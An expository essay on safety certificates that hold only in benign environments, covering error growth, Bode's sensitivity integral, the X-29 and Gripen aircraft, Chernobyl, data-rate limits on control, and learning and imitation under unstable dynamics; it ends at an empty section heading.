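# Safety certificates that only work when the environment is already benign

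## What a safety certificate promises and what it assumes

A safety certificate is a proof, statistical bound or test result showing that a system will stay within safe limits if certain listed assumptions hold. Control engineers write certificates for autopilots and robots, programmers for operating systems, and banks for the positions their traders hold. Some assumptions concern the system itself, and others concern its environment, meaning everything the system acts on or receives input from, such as machines, markets, users and other AI systems.

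Many safety certificates hold only in a benign environment, where errors shrink on their own, actions are reversible, people are honest and reactions to the system are weak. In such an environment, most mistakes do little lasting harm even without a certificate. People tend to want guarantees most when at least one of these properties is missing, so it matters how much of a certificate still holds in those cases.

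### A conditional promise

Whatever its subject, a certificate has the form of an if-then statement. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write it as a formula for cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and drones whose software acts on the physical world:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) together imply (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is a model of the system, x is the data and tools that engineers used at design time, w is the real system, e is its environment, and u is all four together. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has the property Ĝ, and the assumptions A are true of the model and the world jointly, then the deployed system has the corresponding property G. A mathematician can prove that the model has Ĝ, but A is a claim about the world, and further proof about the model does not make it more likely to be true. One of the survey's examples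 is a monitor whose error rate engineers calibrate on recorded data. Its guarantee holds only if data in operation follow the same distribution as the recordings. If the distribution shifts, the stated confidence is no longer reliable, even though the calculation was correct.

Nothing follows from the formula when A is false. The system may fail, or it may stay safe because its designers assumed more than they needed. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin et al., 2021) defines an assumption as safety-relevant if its failure makes safety unlikely, with a numerical bound on the chance of safety. Given one such bound for the model and another for the assumption, the chance that the real system stays safe after the assumption fails is at most their sum. Such an assumption is worth monitoring because an alarm signals probable danger as well as the loss of a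 proof.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with one of the best-known correctness proofs in computing, publish the assumptions behind their proofs. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the hardware works, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory are absent or do not misbehave. The developers know that one assumption is false, because the proof that secrets do not leak requires a hardware model with every channel through which information could escape, and their model omits timing. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model. The developers consider the list a strength because a user who wants to trust the system can check a few specific points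 instead of thousands of lines of code.

There is good evidence that failures cluster at these points. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, all of which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols, though they spent more than eight months looking there. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. One system, Chapar, implemented algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A single lost packet could keep a server's users from ever seeing an update. Three research prototypes are a small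 sample, but the pattern fits the formula, because the proofs held and the problems were in the assumptions, A.

An assumption can also be true for years and then become false when the system is used in a new setting. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that on 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Both of its inertial reference systems, the units that track a rocket's position and attitude, had failed simultaneously. Their software came from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity without protection against large values, and on Ariane 4's early trajectory the number had stayed small. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity faster, so the number became too large to convert. The backup unit failed too because it ran the same software.

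### Feedback, growth factor, loop gain and horizon

Most of the assumptions about the environment concern feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. A thermostat and a room form such a loop because the room's temperature switches the heater on and off, and the heater changes the temperature. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, here the room, the plant. They call a loop stable if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. Feedback can stabilise an unstable plant or, if badly designed, destabilise a stable one.

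A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a fresh error of 0.01 enters at every step, and that each step multiplies the error already present by a number a, the growth factor. After n steps the total is

E(n) = 0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

The system acts over a horizon of 100 steps. A horizon is the number of steps over which a system acts or a guarantee is meant to hold.

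| Growth factor | Total error after n steps | After 100 steps | Step at which the total reaches 1 | The same, with a fresh error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) | just under 0.1 | never | never |
| a = 1 | 0.01 × n | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| a = 1.1 | 0.1 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) | about 1,378 | 26 | 49 |

The component that introduces new errors is equally accurate in every row. With a growth factor of a = 0.9, old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive, so the total never passes 0.1 and a certificate can hold indefinitely. At a = 1, errors accumulate in proportion to time. At a = 1.1, the earliest errors dominate, and making the component ten times more accurate only delays failure from step 26 to step 49. Short tests are a poor guide when a is close to 1. Over 100 steps, growth factors of 0.99 and 1.01 give totals of about 0.63 and 1.7, a difference that might be lost in experimental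 noise. Over 1,000 steps, the totals are about 1 and about 21,000.

The same sum appears in machine learning. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) studies programs that plan by running a learned model of the world forward, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Let Δ be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let K be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. The error after n steps is then at most K times the error after n − 1 steps, plus Δ for the new step. Repeating the argument down to the first step gives the bound Δ × (1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹), which is the formula above with K in place of a. Asadi and colleagues use the smaller of the K values for the learned model and the true environment. The bound is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel, but the paper shows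 that it is tight for deterministic linear models. When K is above 1, the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. Developers who plan with learned models therefore often keep the runs short, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, which means accepting a shorter horizon.

Loop gain describes the same danger for a system and its environment together. It is the share of a disturbance that comes back, in the same direction, after one trip through both. With a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance of size 1 returns as 0.5, then as 0.25, and so on, adding up to 2 including the original. For a loop gain g below 1, the disturbance grows to 1/(1 − g) times its original size, so a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or more the disturbance does not die out, which is why a microphone near its own loudspeaker howls.

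Loop gain depends on both the system and its environment, so testing the system alone cannot reveal it. Suppose a system passes on 0.8 of any change in its input. On a test bench, where none of its output returns as input, it damps every disturbance. If the environment returns half of what it receives, the loop gain is 0.4 and disturbances still fade. If the environment returns 1.5 times what it receives, the loop gain is 1.2 and disturbances grow, even though the system hasn't changed.

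Language models further complicate the horizon because one mistake can make the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define a model's horizon as the first step at which its chance of having made no mistakes drops below a threshold, usually one half. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, the horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 percent. To test whether accuracy stays constant, they gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, a task that required no planning or knowledge from training. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

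Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history, inserting wrong answers at rates they chose. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, including larger models. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect. A certificate based on accuracy with clean histories would therefore overstate the horizon for models that answer directly. This per-step measure differs from the better-known "time horizon" of the evaluation group METR. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that METR's measure rates whole tasks by the time a human would need for them.

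### Four properties of a benign environment

The calculation above covers one kind of benign environment, in which errors die out. Where they do not, doing nothing is unsafe. An unstable aircraft left alone pitches further and further from level flight, so a certificate for its autopilot must also cover how quickly the autopilot makes each correction and whether it keeps correcting without interruption.

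Reversibility is a separate matter because an error can be permanent without growing. Engineers who let a robot learn by trial and error assume they can return it to its starting point with reasonable effort. But even a small mistake can be impossible to undo, as when a robot drives down a staircase it cannot climb or a program erases the only copy of a file. An average over many trials can hide this problem, since one such mistake may prevent all later trials.

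Honesty matters because random and deliberate faults need different arguments. If a dangerous input comes up once in a billion random trials, a tester can reasonably call the system reliable, but an attacker needs to find that input only once. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 case in which ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One of the main theorems is that, for any input below one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original data. The blogger had another AI agent test the program on more than 105 million malformed inputs, and the proved code showed no memory errors. But a crafted file of 156 bytes, whose header gave an absurdly large size, crashed the program through an unverified part and exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime,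 the software on which every Lean program runs. An honest compressor would never write such a header. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar flaw in Verdi, another of their three systems, where a client could hide a second command inside a request and make the server return wrong answers to later requests.

The remaining property is that the world reacts weakly, meaning the loop gain is well below 1. Rain forecasts satisfy this because their effect on the clouds is negligible. Bank risk limits can violate it. If many banks have similar limits that force them to sell when prices fall, their selling lowers prices further and triggers more sales. Each bank may have estimated its risk correctly from past prices and still be wrong about a market in which all the banks act on their estimates.

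### What published guarantees assume

To find out how often researchers state such assumptions, Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the checking of systems while they operate. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in three rounds of coding. In the first round, they marked each guarantee, its assumptions and any stated consequences of an assumption failing. They looked for cues such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". In the second, they tagged each item, using 14 kinds of tag for assumptions and 9 for guarantees. In the third, they grouped the assumption tags into four categories. An item could have several tags, so the percentages are based on 637 assumption tags and 496 guarantee tags. Two coders independently coded a sample of 10 to 20 percent to check consistency.

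Modelling assumptions, which concern the mathematical description of the system and its accuracy, made up 53.8 percent of the tags. Assumptions about the environment and other agents made up 7.1 percent. Li and colleagues give no separate figure for human behaviour, but their other figures leave only 1.9 percent, or about a dozen tags, for human behaviour, faults and tampering combined. Among guarantees, safety was the most common, at 27 percent. Resilience, which covers recovery from faults and graceful degradation (a guarantee that weakens in proportion to how badly its assumptions fail), made up 4 percent. Many of the safety guarantees also hold only if the system starts inside a declared set of states, so they don't help an operator whose system has already left that set.

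The survey does not show that guarantees depend little on the environment. An equation for how a plant moves includes an assumption about whether errors grow, which this scheme would probably count as modelling. Li and colleagues warn that their broadest modelling tag may include assumptions that belong elsewhere. They also left out research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, so the low figures for people and attackers partly reflect their choice of papers. The survey also covers only what researchers publish, and engineers may check conditions in practice that papers omit for lack of space.

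Li and colleagues excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could count as a violation. The rule suits a database of testable claims, but it leaves unknown how often researchers rely on a benign environment without saying what they mean by it. At least part of the phrase can be made testable. For example, a measurement can refute "no step multiplies an existing error by more than 0.9" or "less than half of any disturbance comes back".

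## Controlling systems whose errors grow

Feedback can keep a rocket upright or an unstable aircraft level, and a proof that the combined loop is stable can be correct. Instability still makes control harder, even when the controller has a perfect model of the plant. It leaves less room for the real loop to differ from the model before the proof stops applying, and it sets minimum speeds for sensing and correction.

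For plants that move continuously, engineers describe error growth with a number p, called an unstable pole. An uncorrected error grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time in seconds. At p = 6, it doubles about every 0.12 seconds. Over a time step of length h, the growth factor is a = e^(ph), so a is above 1 when p is positive. Engineers quote both poles and frequencies in radians per second (rad/s), and 2π rad/s is one cycle per second.

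### Bode's integral

A loop with gain g turns a disturbance into 1/(1 − g) times its original size. The sensitivity function is the same ratio, worked out separately for each frequency of disturbance:

S(jω) = 1/(1 + L(jω))

Here ω is the frequency, j is the square root of −1, and L is the combined response of controller and plant. The sign has changed because a controller subtracts the error it measures. Feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth at frequencies where the size of S is 0.1, and doubles them where it is 2. As L approaches −1, disturbances come back at full strength and S grows without limit.

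In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published a law about S, which he had worked out for amplifiers. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, apply it to spacecraft:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles)

A complex pole contributes only its real part. The law holds for every controller that stabilises the loop, provided that L falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in physical hardware. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces errors and positive where feedback enlarges them. If neither the plant nor the controller has an unstable pole, the right-hand side is zero, so the negative and positive areas cancel exactly. If the plant is unstable, the positive area must exceed the negative area by an amount that depends on the unstable poles.

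This trade-off exists because every control loop responds with some lag. If a disturbance is slow, it is still pushing the same way when the correction arrives, so the correction cancels most of it. A faster disturbance has already reversed when the correction arrives, so the correction adds to it. A more forceful controller cancels more of the slow disturbances but also adds more to the fast ones.

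Stable plants are subject to this too. Ruth and colleagues compared several settings of a controller for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft. Raising the controller's bandwidth from 50 to 150 percent of the design value improved its rejection of slow disturbances but raised the peak of S from 1.34 to 3.29. They advise that the best pointing accuracy may come from a bandwidth well below the maximum that the usual margins allow. Engineers can turn the controller down in this way when the plant is stable, but if they turn it down too far on an unstable plant, the errors start to grow again.

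Many control engineers know the law from *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture by the Honeywell engineer Gunter Stein, later published as Stein (2003). Stein calls the logarithm of S "dirt" and compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Nearly all the dirt has to fit below the loop's available bandwidth, the highest frequency up to which the loop follows its design. Every loop has such a limit because real structures bend and real motors lag. Some theorists had argued that the law hardly matters, because a designer can spread the dirt in a negligibly thin layer over an unlimited range of high frequencies. Stein replies that even a thin layer requires the loop to respond exactly as designed at all those frequencies.

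### The X-29 and the X-59

The X-29 was an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its designers deliberately made it unstable because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the wing, which adds weight and wastes lift. On the X-29 the lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so any upward pitch produced more upward pitch. The designers wanted only slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the lift moves further forward at subsonic speeds, where the unstable pole, the rate at which errors grow, reached 6 rad/s. Stein compares flying such an aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

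To find the best that any controller could do, Stein assumed an idealised shape for S. Its size rises in proportion to frequency up to W1, the highest frequency at which the aircraft needs good performance. It then stays at a peak value M up to the available bandwidth Wa, and equals 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

W1 × (ln M − 1) + (Wa − W1) × ln M = πp

and therefore

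M = exp((πp + W1)/Wa)

For the X-29, Stein took p = 6, W1 = 3 and Wa = 40 rad/s, which gives exp(21.85/40), or about 1.73.

The peak matters because it limits how wrong the model may be. Phase margin is how far the loop's timing can slip, in degrees of a cycle, before the loop becomes unstable. A peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 × arcsin(1/(2M)), which here is about 34 degrees. Military specifications required 45 degrees. The table repeats the calculation with one quantity changed at a time.

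| Case | p | W1 | Wa | Peak M | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-29 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 1.73 | 34° |
| Same hardware, no unstable pole | 0 | 3 | 40 | 1.08 | 55° |
| X-29 with no performance required | 6 | 0 | 40 | 1.60 | 36° |
| X-29 with faster hardware | 6 | 3 | 82 | 1.31 | 45° |

Without the unstable pole, the X-29's hardware would have met the requirement easily. Giving up performance hardly helps, because almost all of the error amplification comes from the term πp. Meeting the requirement would take hardware about twice as fast. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, and for the X-29 the ratio was less than seven.

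Several teams had already spent years using automated tools to design a controller for the X-29, but none found an acceptable one. The aircraft flew only because it received special relief from the specification. Engineers later measured margins in flight that closely matched a realisable version of Stein's curve, which had a phase margin of 35 degrees.

Jared Grauer of NASA's Langley Research Center later checked this analysis against detailed models of the aircraft in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. Grauer confirms that 40 rad/s was a suitable value but disputes Stein's attribution of it to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer. According to NASA's documents, the first bending modes began at about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough. The main constraint was an actuator, a device that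 moves the control surfaces, whose response began to fall off at about 20 rad/s. With the sensor and filters included, the loop in one model had an available bandwidth of about 16 rad/s. Lead compensation, a part of the control law that makes the controller react earlier, raised this to about 40 rad/s.

The correction weakens Stein's claim that available bandwidth is a limit the hardware fixes before anyone designs a controller. Grauer shows that it also depends on the control law. The correction does not affect Bode's integral, which Grauer computed for all three versions of the loop. Each result equaled π times the unstable pole, to the number of decimal places shown.

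Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to make a quieter sonic boom. Its worst unstable pole is at 3.1 rad/s, about half the X-29's. But its structure starts to bend at about 33 rad/s, so engineers could not simply add lead compensation as they had on the X-29. They first set the robustness requirements at the level for generic military aircraft. When these proved hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope, they used an engineering analysis to set lower requirements that suited the aircraft's mission.

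With the available bandwidth estimated from the hardware alone, Stein's formula overestimated the X-59's robustness compared with the detailed models. The margins that Grauer calculated directly from those models were acceptable. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight into what limits a design but is too imprecise to set the limits. With the formula, the X-29 teams would have known early on that their task was marginal, but a certificate needs the detailed models.

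Bode's original derivation assumes a linear controller that does not change over time, so it does not cover learned controllers such as neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) uses information theory to derive related bounds that hold for any causal controller, meaning one that uses only past and present data. The paper treats a machine-learning component as a function from inputs to outputs, so the bounds cover it, though the bounds often assume a linear plant. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) also includes controllers based on reinforcement learning and deep learning. These bounds do not include the further loss of performance from having to learn an unknown plant.

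### How much information a controller needs

A different limit applies when the controller receives its measurements over a link of limited capacity. The data-rate theorem says that the link must carry more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the unstable growth factors:

R > log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …

Suppose an error doubles at every step, and the controller can locate it only to within an interval of width 1. After one step, the interval has width 2. One bit is enough to identify which half contains the error, which brings the width back to 1. With less than one bit per step on average, the interval widens without limit, whatever the controller does. Exactly one bit per step offsets only the doubling, so new disturbances keep widening the interval.

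*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) attributes the earliest versions of the theorem to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul, and says other researchers extended it to noisy plants. Many of the versions rest on the same counting argument. With n bits, a controller can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿ responses. A plant that spreads its states apart faster needs more responses to keep them together.

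Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, determined how many different messages the link must offer at each step if that number is fixed. It is the whole-number part of the growth factor a, plus one. Two messages, or one bit, are therefore enough for any growth factor of at least 1 but less than 2, while a factor of exactly 2 requires three messages.

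A system that is stable in this sense can still have large errors. If no fresh disturbance exceeds B, the smallest error bound that a one-bit link can guarantee is B/(1 − a/2), where a is the growth factor. This bound is about 2.2 times B when a is 1.1, 20 times B when a is 1.9, and 200 times B when a is 1.99. A certificate that guarantees only that the error stays bounded would be true in all three cases.

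Kostina and colleagues show that a one-bit link that loses some messages still works if the fraction that get through, counted over every window of some fixed length, is greater than log₂ a, where a is the growth factor. That is about 59 percent at a growth factor of 1.5 and about 93 percent at 1.9. When the link garbles messages at random, reliability matters as well as quantity. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that the link must then carry a separate stream of messages reliably for each unstable growth factor.

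The data-rate theorem and Bode's integral both involve the sum of the growth rates of the plant's unstable part. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) derives a version for nonlinear plants that reduces to Bode's formula in the linear case. But in practice, one limit can be much harder to satisfy than the other. Stabilizing an unstable pole of 6 rad/s, like the X-29's, requires only about 9 bits per second (6/ln 2). Any flight computer handles far more than that, so the X-29's difficulty was the speed of its hardware, which a check of the data rate alone would have missed.

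The classical theorem assumes that the sensor measures the state perfectly and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, extend it to information lost in the sensor itself. They measure how much information each new reading adds about the unstable part of the state, given all earlier readings. On average, this added information must be at least the same sum of logarithms, whatever method turns the readings into actions, and even if the sensor is nonlinear.

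They also give an upper bound on this quantity that engineers can calculate. If the bound is below the sum, control is impossible. For example, suppose a sensor's signal stays between −c and c, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The bound is then ½ log₂(1 + c²/σ²) bits per reading. An error that doubles at every step needs at least one bit, so c must be at least 1.73 times σ. If c is smaller, a better controller won't help, and engineers can replace the sensor instead.

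Passing this test does not prove safety. The positive result of Li, Liu and colleagues covers only plants without new disturbances, and it can require additional information if the controller's remaining uncertainty keeps moving further from a bell curve at a steady rate. For some sensors, including linear ones with Gaussian noise, it requires no additional information.

### Why a slow supervisor can be useless

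Delay and a limited data rate harm control in separate ways. If a correction arrives d steps late, the error it was meant for has grown by a factor of a at each step and is now aᵈ times as large. Kostina and colleagues prove that a constant delay doesn't change the required number of messages. The controller can still keep the error bounded, but the bound is larger by a factor of aᵈ, and disturbances during the delay increase it further.

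Suppose a fault creates an error of 0.01, the safety limit is 1, and a supervisor always makes the right correction but needs time to do so. Even with no further disturbances, whether the error stays within the limit until the correction depends on its growth factor.

| Growth factor | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | Last step with the error below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0035 | 0.00005 | no limit |
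| 1.1 | 0.026 | 1.17 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | over 6 million | 11 |
| 2 | 10.2 | over 10 trillion | 6 |

A supervisor who takes 50 steps to respond does no harm in the first row, where the error disappears without help, but is too late in all the others. Noticing the error earlier, at 0.001, gives the supervisor only 24 more steps at a growth factor of 1.1 and three or four more at a factor of 2. An approval process that works well for a stable plant may therefore give no protection once errors grow.

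Leong and Doyle (2016) prove in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that when a person with reaction delay τ balances a stick with unstable pole p, the worst-case amplification of errors in what they see is at least e^(τp). This is the continuous-time form of aᵈ, and it holds however skilfully the brain uses the information. With a visual delay of about 0.3 seconds and the masses they assume for the arm and stick, this bound is about 2.6 for a 1.5-metre stick and about 20 for a 15-centimetre one. Short sticks fall faster, so people find them harder to balance, and very short ones impossible. Looking at a low point on the stick also makes balancing harder.

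Aircraft have much less time to spare. In Grauer's digital model of the X-29 at Mach 0.9, the control loop has a phase margin of 35 degrees at a frequency of 14.3 rad/s, so about 43 milliseconds of added delay would make it unstable. A pilot who needed 0.3 seconds to notice a failure would be too slow to serve as the backup.

### The Gripen and Chernobyl

Bode's integral and the delay calculation both assume that the actuators can carry out the controller's commands. An unstable plant diverges faster the further it is from balance, but an actuator has limited force and speed, so the controller can recover only from a limited set of states around balance. When Stein simulated the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move, small commands produced ordinary responses. Once the surfaces reached their top speed, a very small further increase in the command made the aircraft diverge.

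The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, on one of its first test flights. Investigators found that the pilot and the flight control system had worked against each other, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. The control surfaces could not move fast enough, so the aircraft responded late and the pilot's corrections amplified the swings they were meant to stop. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed at an air show in Stockholm in August 1993, for similar reasons. Earlier tests had shown that extreme stick movements could cause a loss of control, as Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* reported at the time. The eventual remedy was a software filter that limits stick movements when the surfaces approach their maximum speed, according to FlightGlobal.

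A certificate for small movements did not cover the large ones that a pilot makes in trouble. The new filter addressed this by limiting the pilot's commands to what the control surfaces could follow.

The Chernobyl reactor was stable in normal use but unstable at low power. The equations for neutrons in a reactor are inherently unstable, but in common designs the fuel and the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, supply stabilising feedback, as the European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor* explains. In the Chernobyl design, more steam in the cooling tubes strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Other effects outweighed this feedback at the full power of 3,200 megawatts but not at low power, so the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts.

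Stein's account of the accident draws on a 1986 seminar and reflects what was known that year. On the night of the accident, operators preparing a test let the power fall to 30 megawatts, then withdrew control rods to raise it to 200. Only six to eight rods remained in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. The operators also switched off automatic shutdown circuits twice. When the test began, steam built up and the controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly. From the final rise in power, Stein estimates an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 rad/s, which means that power doubles in less than half a second.

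That is slow by aircraft standards, roughly the rate at which a ten-foot stick falls. Stein argues that automatic shutdown could have saved the plant until quite late in the sequence if the operators had been unable to disable it. The reactor's safety depended on the assumption that it would stay in its stable range, which was true only as long as people followed a written rule.

### What safe operation of unstable plants requires

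People can operate unstable plants safely. The X-29 completed its test programme without an accident. The second redesign of the Gripen's control laws succeeded, and Saab completed the delivery of 30 aircraft in 1996. But an unstable aircraft depends entirely on its controller, and Stein writes that "if the controller fails, you eject or you die." Passenger jets are weaker evidence than they may seem. The Airbus A320 uses computers to carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, but the aircraft itself is stable. If those computers fail in cruise, the crew can keep flying and bring it down with a mechanical backup.

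The successes show that engineers can control an unstable system if they meet demanding requirements. They need an accurate model of the plant, hardware that responds much faster than the plant's errors grow, and commands and disturbances small enough for the actuators to handle. The controller must also never stop working, although Stein puts the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment at one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours.

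Engineers usually guard against such failures with redundancy. A system needs 2f + 1 channels in total to outvote f failed ones, so surviving one failure takes three channels. If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour and the failures are independent, the chance that two of three fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a design error can disable every copy at once, as happened with Ariane 5's identical inertial units. The X-29 therefore carried three digital channels and three analogue backups with simpler control laws.

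Growing errors also make voting harder. The channels read slightly different sensor data, and if the control law contains an unstable element, the differences grow until healthy channels disagree. Even if the growth factor is exactly 1, the channels can eventually drift apart past any fixed threshold. Engineers can prevent this by making the channels share their data, but the links between them must then be highly reliable too.

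## Learning from data and imitation when errors grow

The engineers who struggled with the X-29 at least had a good model of it. A learning system has to learn the plant's behavior from data or copy someone who already controls it. Learning always leaves small errors, so the system's guarantee depends on whether those errors grow.

### Finding a first stabilising controller

Suppose a learner faces a linear plant

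xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + noise

where x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u is the learner's action, and the matrices A and B are unknown. Researchers usually measure success by regret, the extra cost that a learner runs up compared with a reference policy, here the best controller for someone who knows A and B. In the best published bounds, regret grows only with the square root of time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But many of the algorithms need a stabilising controller to start from, as Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, point out. A learner that has one can experiment for as long as it likes, because errors fade between experiments. Such a guarantee leaves out the cost and danger of finding the first controller.

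Earlier results bounded the number of samples needed to learn a stabilizing controller for a linear system from data alone. The bound was a polynomial in the state dimension n, multiplied by a constant that depends on the system. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that this constant can grow exponentially with n. The hard cases are underactuated systems, which have fewer inputs than states, so the controller can influence some states only through others.

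In the paper's simplest example, the controller pushes on state 2, which affects state 1 with strength α. State 1 has a growth factor of exactly 1, so its errors never fade by themselves. The controller needs the correct sign of α, because a push in the wrong direction increases the error. If α is small, noise hides its effect, and the learner needs roughly 1/α² samples to find the sign. If the push instead travelled down a chain in which each link passes on half of what it receives, with noise only at the far end, the signal after n links would be 1/2ⁿ of its original size. The number of samples needed would then grow like 4ⁿ, which is about a thousand for five links, a million for ten and a billion for fifteen.

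The plants in the proof do not even have growing errors, since Tsiamis and colleagues assume that no growth factor exceeds 1. The learner may also experiment freely as long as the average energy of its actions is bounded. A growth factor above 1 puts the learner under time pressure, although large errors are at least easy to see.

Some plants are easy to learn. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the difficulty grows at most exponentially with the controllability index, provided that the links between states are not too weak. This index is roughly the number of steps before the learner's actions can influence every state. It is 1 for a plant with a separate actuator for every state, so extra actuators can make a plant much easier to learn.

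Identifying a plant accurately is not always enough to stabilise it. In 2023, Xiong Zeng and colleagues described plants that are easy to identify, because noise excites every state, but still require exponentially many samples to stabilise. Even a small remaining uncertainty can include two possible plants, with no single controller that stabilises both.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning avoids risky experiments by using recordings of an expert doing the task. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a function that predicts the expert's action from the current state. Robots and self-driving cars learn this way, and language models learn similarly by predicting the next word of human text.

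The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the consequences in 2010. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states, and that after its first mistake it may fail at every remaining step. By step t, the chance that it has made a mistake is at most tε. Adding this up over T steps gives an expected total of at most about εT²/2 failed steps, so failures can grow with the square of the run's length. With ε = 0.001, the imitator fails on average at up to 5 steps out of 100, but up to 500 out of 1,000. A car behaves like this if it leaves the road and its training data contains no examples of driving back on.

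DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing data. Ross and Bagnell introduced it with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. The imitator runs its current policy, and the expert says what they would have done in each state it reached. The imitator then trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is then at most about uTε, which grows only in proportion to the horizon. With u = 5 and the same ε, the imitator loses at most about 5 steps out of 1,000 instead of 500. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the imitator itself reaches, which may be harder to keep low.

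The constant u depends on how benign the environment is. A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane can steer back within seconds, so u is small however long the journey is. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. The same happens if errors grow so fast that even the expert cannot recover. DAgger also requires running a partly trained policy in the real environment, which is hard to justify on an unstable aircraft.

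When actions are discrete, like chess moves or words, plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, can entirely remove the dependence on the horizon under suitable conditions. A counting argument illustrates why. Suppose the expert follows one of a million candidate rules, and the learner picks a rule that matches all of 1,000 recorded runs. A rule that differs from the expert's in 2 percent of runs would match all 1,000 with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion. Even if all million candidates were that bad, the chance that any of them matched would be below 0.2 percent. The length of a run does not enter the calculation, because a longer run offers more chances to go wrong but also provides more evidence. The argument requires that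 the expert's rule is among the candidates, that the same rule applies at every step, and that the total penalty for a run stays within a fixed range.

### Why a stable plant is not enough

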